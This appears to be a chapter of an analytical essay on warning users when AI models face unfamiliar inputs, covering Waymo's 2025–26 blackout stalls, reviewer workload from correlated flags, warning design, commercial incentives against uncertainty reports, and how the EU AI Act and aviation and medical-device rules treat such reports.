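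According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and replies slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops, such as waits in ordinary traffic, had nothing to do with dark signals.

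*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo apologised at the hearing but would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

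CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing describes slow replies to an unusual number of requests and doesn't mention the lost contact. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

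The cars had a rule for dark signals, so their requests were not extrapolation reports. But a system that refers unfamiliar inputs to people can fail in the same way, because an unfamiliar event usually affects more than one input. A blackout presents every car with dark signals at the same time, and a new scanner changes every image a hospital takes.

Suppose a hospital's software checks n images a day and flags each with probability p. If any two flags on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily number of flags is

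np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 images and a 2 percent chance of a flag, the hospital gets 20 flags on an average day. If the flags are independent, the standard deviation is 4.4, and a team that can review 35 images a day will almost never fall behind. With a correlation of only 0.01 between flags, the standard deviation is 14.7, and the same team will fall behind regularly. A new scanner that made half the images look unfamiliar would produce 500 flags in a day, which would take 83 hours to review at ten minutes each.

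Flags can also burden people who have no good way to respond to them. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses in Thai clinics who used a Google system to screen eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The system rejected about a fifth of the images for low quality, often caused by poor lighting. Under the original procedure, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable. Google later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images along with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. The software could keep its strict standard because a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

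### Designing the warning

A warning that names the unfamiliar feature lets the doctor reason about how the prediction might be wrong. If she reads that the patient is ten years older than anyone in the training data, and she knows that complications become more common with age, she can treat the 12 percent estimate as probably too low. From a bare unfamiliarity score of 97 out of 100, she learns only that she should be careful. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also wanted to know what a confidence level was based on, and one suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer.

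However, none of the experiments described here compared a named feature with a bare score, and extra detail may not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept correct recommendations but no better at rejecting incorrect ones.

The warning could also suggest what to do next. Park and colleagues had in mind consumers who take their own medical photographs, often in poor light or with the wrong framing. Someone who learns that a picture is too dark can take another. For the surgical patient, a message might read:

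"Age 70 is outside the training range of 25 to 60. This estimate has not been tested on patients over 60. Consider an anaesthetist's assessment."

The step a user takes after a warning has to be easy. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would skip checking sources if she was in a hurry, and others liked designs that quoted the relevant passage. The researchers cite *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, as evidence that people make more use of sources when they can open them within the answer. A suggestion to consult a specialist will help little in a clinic that doesn't have one.

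A developer can limit fatigue by showing flags only where the stakes are high. In the survey, people cared much more about a chatbot's doubts on health than on games. But users may be reassured when they see no flag, much as Park and colleagues' participants were by high scores, so a product that checks only some inputs should make clear which ones it hasn't checked. The stakes also depend on the decision. A note that a patient is unfamiliar to the model should be more prominent when the doctor is choosing whether to operate than when she is scheduling a follow-up call.

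A team sized for average demand will be too small when demand peaks. According to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be ample when cars rarely need help. But if all 829 of the cars that passed through the blackout area had needed help at once, each assistant would have had about 12 waiting, even if no one was helping cars in other cities. Outsiders have little basis for judging how many assistants would be enough. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies a US senator questioned about remote assistance disclosed how often their assistants intervened.

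Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operators for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and for joint exercises to test them. California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of a designated emergency area within two minutes, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Companies have to meet these limits even during a surge.

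Few organisations could afford enough reviewers for the busiest hour, but they may not need that many if one decision can settle many flags. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A hospital could likewise group its 500 flags by scanner, have a specialist examine a sample from each group, and decide whether to trust the model on that scanner's images. Until then, staff could read the images without the model.

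Sorting the queue would also help. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He points out that some stopped cars were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. In a hospital, the equivalent is reviewing a patient due in surgery this afternoon before one with an appointment next month.

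Settling many flags together is risky because a wrong decision about a region or a scanner affects every case in the group. It also requires someone to have foreseen that kind of event. In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service again after several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A map of districts without power would not have shown which streets were flooded.

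## Commercial incentives and legal duties

A company may know how to design a good warning and still prefer not to show one. In an essay from September 2025, the machine learning researcher Wei Xing argued that makers of consumer chatbots will make that choice. He was responding to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues that laboratories stop rewarding models for guessing. His argument runs as follows:

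1. Users prefer confident answers and would abandon a chatbot that often admitted it didn't know.
2. Working out how uncertain an answer is takes more computing than just giving the answer.
3. A company that admits uncertainty therefore has higher costs than its silent rivals and loses users to them.

Xing concludes that consumer products will continue to sound confident. He was writing about chatbots that decline to answer, whereas a system that warns users it is extrapolating still gives an answer. But the warning also makes the answer look less certain, so a company might avoid it for the same reasons.

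### Whether users leave

Xing imagines a chatbot that declines 30 percent of questions, a rate he estimated himself, and predicts that it would lose users. His evidence about users is an anecdote from an air-quality project, where people engaged less with displays that showed uncertainty than with confident ones. This may not apply to chatbots, since someone checking air quality may want something quite different from someone asking about a drug.

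Experiments partly support him. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues added first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", to a language model's search answers. Users answered more accurately, but they had less confidence in the model's answers and were less willing to act on them. A company that judged the hedges by how readily people used its answers would have removed them, even though they made users more accurate.

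*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that refusing some questions makes a chatbot more convincing when it does answer, an effect a company might hope for. Participants did not see the chatbot's definite answers as any more confident, and they saw false answers as more confident than refusals. The experiment shows how confident the system seemed to people, not whether they would use it again.

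Other research is more encouraging. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than badly judged ones. It also cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure" make people more likely to check the information themselves. Checking is good for users, but it may take them to another company's website. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, most people said they wanted to know when a chatbot's answer about health was uncertain, but people don't always choose products that match the preferences they report in surveys.

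None of these results shows whether people switch products, which is what Xing's argument depends on. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini provides some indirect evidence. The model declined a large share of the factual questions in SimpleQA, so a high rate of declined answers on hard questions is evidently not enough to keep a model off the market. But these questions are much harder than what most people ask, so everyday users would have seen far fewer refusals.

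### Costs and rivals

Some methods of detecting extrapolation, such as generating several answers and comparing them, add to computing costs. A company could keep these costs down by instead checking features that the model has already computed.

The claim about rivals depends on the claim about users. Suppose two companies each have 50 million users, and either would lose 5 million to the other if it alone displayed warnings. The table gives the first company's users in millions.

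| | Rival stays silent | Rival displays warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays silent | 50 | 55 |
| Company displays warnings | 45 | 50 |

Suppose two companies offer competing chatbots, and each would have 5 million more users if it didn't warn them when its chatbot was extrapolating, whatever the other company did. Neither displays warnings, and each has 50 million users, the same number it would have if both displayed them. A law requiring warnings from both companies would therefore not make either lose users to the other, although some people might stop using chatbots altogether. If users preferred a chatbot with warnings, both companies would add them without a law.

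### Who pays for a wrong answer

Xing makes an exception for medicine, finance and logistics, where he expects errors to cost more than checks. A check pays for itself if

sL > c,

where s is the share of decisions in which it prevents an error, L is the loss from an error, and c is the average cost of checking a decision, including the review of flagged cases.

In the earlier example of a million inputs, the detector flagged 53,500, 4,000 of them correctly. Suppose each review costs $5, the computing costs almost nothing, and reviewers correct the model's answer on half of the 4,000 unfamiliar inputs. The reviews then cost $267,500 and prevent 2,000 errors, so the check is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $134. Sending a truckload of goods to the wrong city could easily cost that much, unlike a wrong answer to a trivia question.

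A company has a reason to check whether its model is extrapolating only if the company itself bears the loss from a wrong prediction. A lender loses the money it lent when it approves a bad loan, but when it rejects a reliable applicant it loses only the interest she would have paid, and it never finds out that she was reliable. It therefore has good reason to check approvals but little reason to check rejections. Commercial incentives would do little to protect the young, highly educated immigrant in Yousefzadeh and Cao's example if a model wrongly rejected her. In medicine, the patient suffers the complication, and the software company pays for it only if a contract, a regulator or a court requires it to.

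JMP and DataRobot both sell professionals software that checks for unfamiliar inputs. These customers have a financial reason to want the checks. For example, an analyst who uses JMP to find the best settings for a factory will waste her own company's money if the software recommends an impossible combination.

Yousefzadeh and Cao argue instead that transparency could help sell a system to wary physicians. They offer no evidence from sales or physicians, and the experiment with first-person hedges suggests that they may make users less willing to act on a single answer. But a hospital chooses a product once and its doctors use it for years, so a vendor could still gain from reports of extrapolation that make each estimate less persuasive if doctors come to rely on the product as a whole.

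Reports could also help some vendors win contracts. Suppose a hospital tests two surgical models on its own past patients. One flags 30 percent of the patients because its training set included nobody over 60, and the other flags 2 percent because its training set was broader. The second vendor would want the hospital to see both figures. If enough buyers asked for such tests, they would suspect a vendor that refused of hiding a poor result. The comparison works only if both products use the same test to flag patients, since the first vendor could also reach 2 percent by raising its threshold.

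### Reports that companies design themselves

Leading chatbot makers already publish some information about uncertainty, but much of it describes a model as a whole. Anthropic publishes figures on how often its models decline factual questions, and OpenAI has published guidelines that rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Neither shows a user whether the training data contained much about the subject of her question. Outsiders can seldom work this out either, because developers disclose particularly little about that data.

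A company that adds extrapolation reports to its product decides what they measure, when they appear and how they are worded. A company that wanted to show fewer warnings than the convex hull test raised could instead check only whether a person's age was within the training range, and truthfully report that almost nobody was outside it.

A company could also mislead users by calling its measure of familiarity a "confidence score", the term Park and colleagues used, or it could put the flag in a log that customers rarely open.

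Outside tests would make it harder for a vendor to make a weak detector look good by choosing a convenient threshold. A buyer could run the product on a fixed set of familiar and unfamiliar cases and measure how many of each it flagged, separately for different groups of people. The vendor could still keep its method secret. Chemical regulators have a similar safeguard, since under the OECD framework they should be able to verify for themselves whether a substance is within a model's declared domain.

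### The proposed clause and the adopted law

Yousefzadeh and Cao proposed making extrapolation reports compulsory through an addition to Article 13 of the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Every decision by an AI system would have to come with information on whether the model had extrapolated and, if so, the attributes of the extrapolation. Article 10 of the draft required developers to identify possible gaps or shortcomings in their data, and Yousefzadeh and Cao expected it to give people a basis for questioning any extrapolation the reports revealed.

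The clause does not define extrapolation, so a company could have complied by checking only one variable. Its placement in Article 13 would also have limited its reach. In the adopted Act, that article covers only high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or job candidates. It entitles the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to information from the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name). A rejected loan applicant would still have depended on the bank to pass on the report.

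The adopted Act does not include the clause. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, current as of July 2026, providers have two main duties. They must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and they must supply instructions that cover, among other things, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and give specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training data.

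For the surgical model, the instructions could therefore state that the training set covered patients from 25 to 60. The hospital would learn this before it used the model, but the doctor would have to remember it when a man of 70 arrived, and a list of age limits would not warn her about unfamiliar combinations of characteristics. Article 13 gives providers much more reason to describe the limits they know about than to build software that finds others.

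The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring a report. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. A lawyer could argue that a doctor can't make that decision for a man of 70 if the screen looks the same as it does for a man of 45. The provider could reply that these abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and that the Act allows it to leave some oversight measures, such as staff training, to the hospital. The argument against the provider is strongest for a simple range check, because built-in measures depend on technical feasibility and a check that needs two numbers per variable is plainly feasible.

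The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its environment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets this as a requirement for fallback and uncertainty management, with methods that include drift detection. But the article doesn't mention uncertainty, and it permits, but does not require, backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that such general wording needs detailed standards to complement it. A standard that specified a test for unfamiliar inputs could achieve much of what the proposed clause was meant to.

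None of the three articles mentions extrapolation or requires a report with each decision. The closest thing in the Act to a duty about individual decisions is a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if it significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit and employment. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, says that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A loan applicant could argue that she can't challenge a decision effectively unless the bank tells her that the model had no data on people like her.

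This right could give a bank a reason to find out whether its model extrapolated, at least for rejected applicants who might ask. But the bank only has to respond to a request, and it may not have the training data. In the version of the Act that the Council of the EU published in 2024, Article 25 could help with the lack of data by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A company that builds a credit model on top of someone else's model could use this to ask for a summary of the training data.

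### Reports as evidence

A flag creates a record that can help or hurt a defendant in court. Suppose the 70-year-old patient has complications and sues. If the software displayed a flag, the developer can show that it told the doctor about the model's limits. The hospital can show that it took care if an anaesthetist then reviewed the case. Otherwise, the flag is evidence that the hospital was warned the estimate was doubtful and used it anyway.

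The developer and the hospital therefore have different interests. A developer can protect itself by flagging many cases, because the hospital pays for the reviews. If most of the flags were false alarms, staff would soon learn to dismiss them. The hospital would then have a long record of ignored warnings, any of which a patient's lawyer could use against it. The hospital would be safer with fewer, more precise flags and a written rule for how staff should respond to each level of warning.

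A developer might hope to avoid trouble by not measuring extrapolation, and the AI Act's rules on records leave room for this. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help to identify risky situations. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The version from the Council of the EU contains the same duty for deployers and lets authorities obtain a provider's logs on a reasoned request. A flag for an unfamiliar patient seems to belong in such a log. But the article on logging does not expressly require software to calculate an extrapolation score, and without a score there is no flag to record.

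Other duties depend on what a company knows. A provider that becomes aware of certain serious risks must investigate them immediately, and a deployer that has reason to suspect such a risk must suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities. A hospital whose software flagged a third of its patients would find it hard to claim that it had no reason for concern, but without the flags it might never have noticed a problem. Such rules can discourage a company from looking for problems unless another rule requires it to look, as the proposed clause would have done by making every provider measure extrapolation.

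However, failing to warn users about extrapolation may not protect a developer from liability. A developer that trained a model on patients aged 25 to 60 can easily foresee that hospitals will use it on older patients, and Article 13 requires the instructions to cover foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, also treats software as a product and allows courts to order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence. A developer without an extrapolation check would have no extrapolation flags to disclose, but the ages in its training data could be just as damaging to its case.

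### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), they would otherwise have applied from August 2026 to systems such as credit scoring and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

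| Product | How Articles 13 to 15 apply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk model that assesses loan applicants | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical model sold as a high-risk medical device | Directly, unless the Commission limits them | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI component of an aircraft | Through separate aviation rules | Depends on those rules |
| General consumer chatbot | Usually not at all | None |

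The right to an explanation is in a part of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it should have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It is unclear whether a loan applicant can rely on the right before December 2027.

The law also exempts many systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A hospital could buy a surgical model in 2031 and receive none of the information that Article 13 requires, because another hospital bought the same model in July 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

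While legislators were still negotiating the delay, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported warnings that it would encourage companies to launch risky systems early. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption a loophole. The exemption could also discourage improvements to older products, because a significant design change brings the full set of duties into force. A provider might therefore hesitate to retrain its model on older patients or build in a new detector. Adding a separate program that only displays a range warning would probably be a smaller change, but the Omnibus does not make clear which changes count as significant.

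Consumer chatbots, the products in Xing's argument, are mostly outside these rules. The duties that apply to them come from Article 50 and include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* page gives the start date for these duties as 2 August 2026. A chatbot can comply and still answer an unfamiliar question as confidently as a familiar one, so the Act does almost nothing to change the choice between the two silent rivals.

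### Medical devices and aircraft

Medical-device regulators have focused on what users should know before they use a device. In October 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published principles for devices that use machine learning. One principle is that users should have ready access to information about acceptable inputs, known limitations and the data behind the model. A hospital could use that information to compare products before buying. The principles are not binding, though, and a vendor could satisfy this one with a page in the manual. Coleman's proposal to compare each patient's image with the device's data would go further, but he wants it to be voluntary, so it would depend on hospitals asking for it.

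The EU AI Act's requirements for medical devices may change again before they take effect. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products covered by those laws. If it limited Article 13 or 14 for medical devices, the case for a warning on the doctor's screen would rest on device law instead.

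Aircraft have a separate regime, so Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's AI Act do not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had already gone further than the Act in one respect. Under its first guidance on machine learning, published in December 2021, developers should monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they guarantee its performance, and the system should tell users when an input falls outside these limits. This is close to an extrapolation report for each input, with a boundary that the developer declares in advance.

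Guidance does not have the force of law, but a manufacturer and its competitors all need the agency's approval. Checking inputs therefore becomes, in practice, a condition of entering the market, and a company that does it is not at a disadvantage to one that stays silent. The agency can also examine the declared range and the detector before approval, which limits the developer's ability to choose a flattering test. It has less control over the cockpit, where a pilot who has seen too many false alarms may ignore a correct one.
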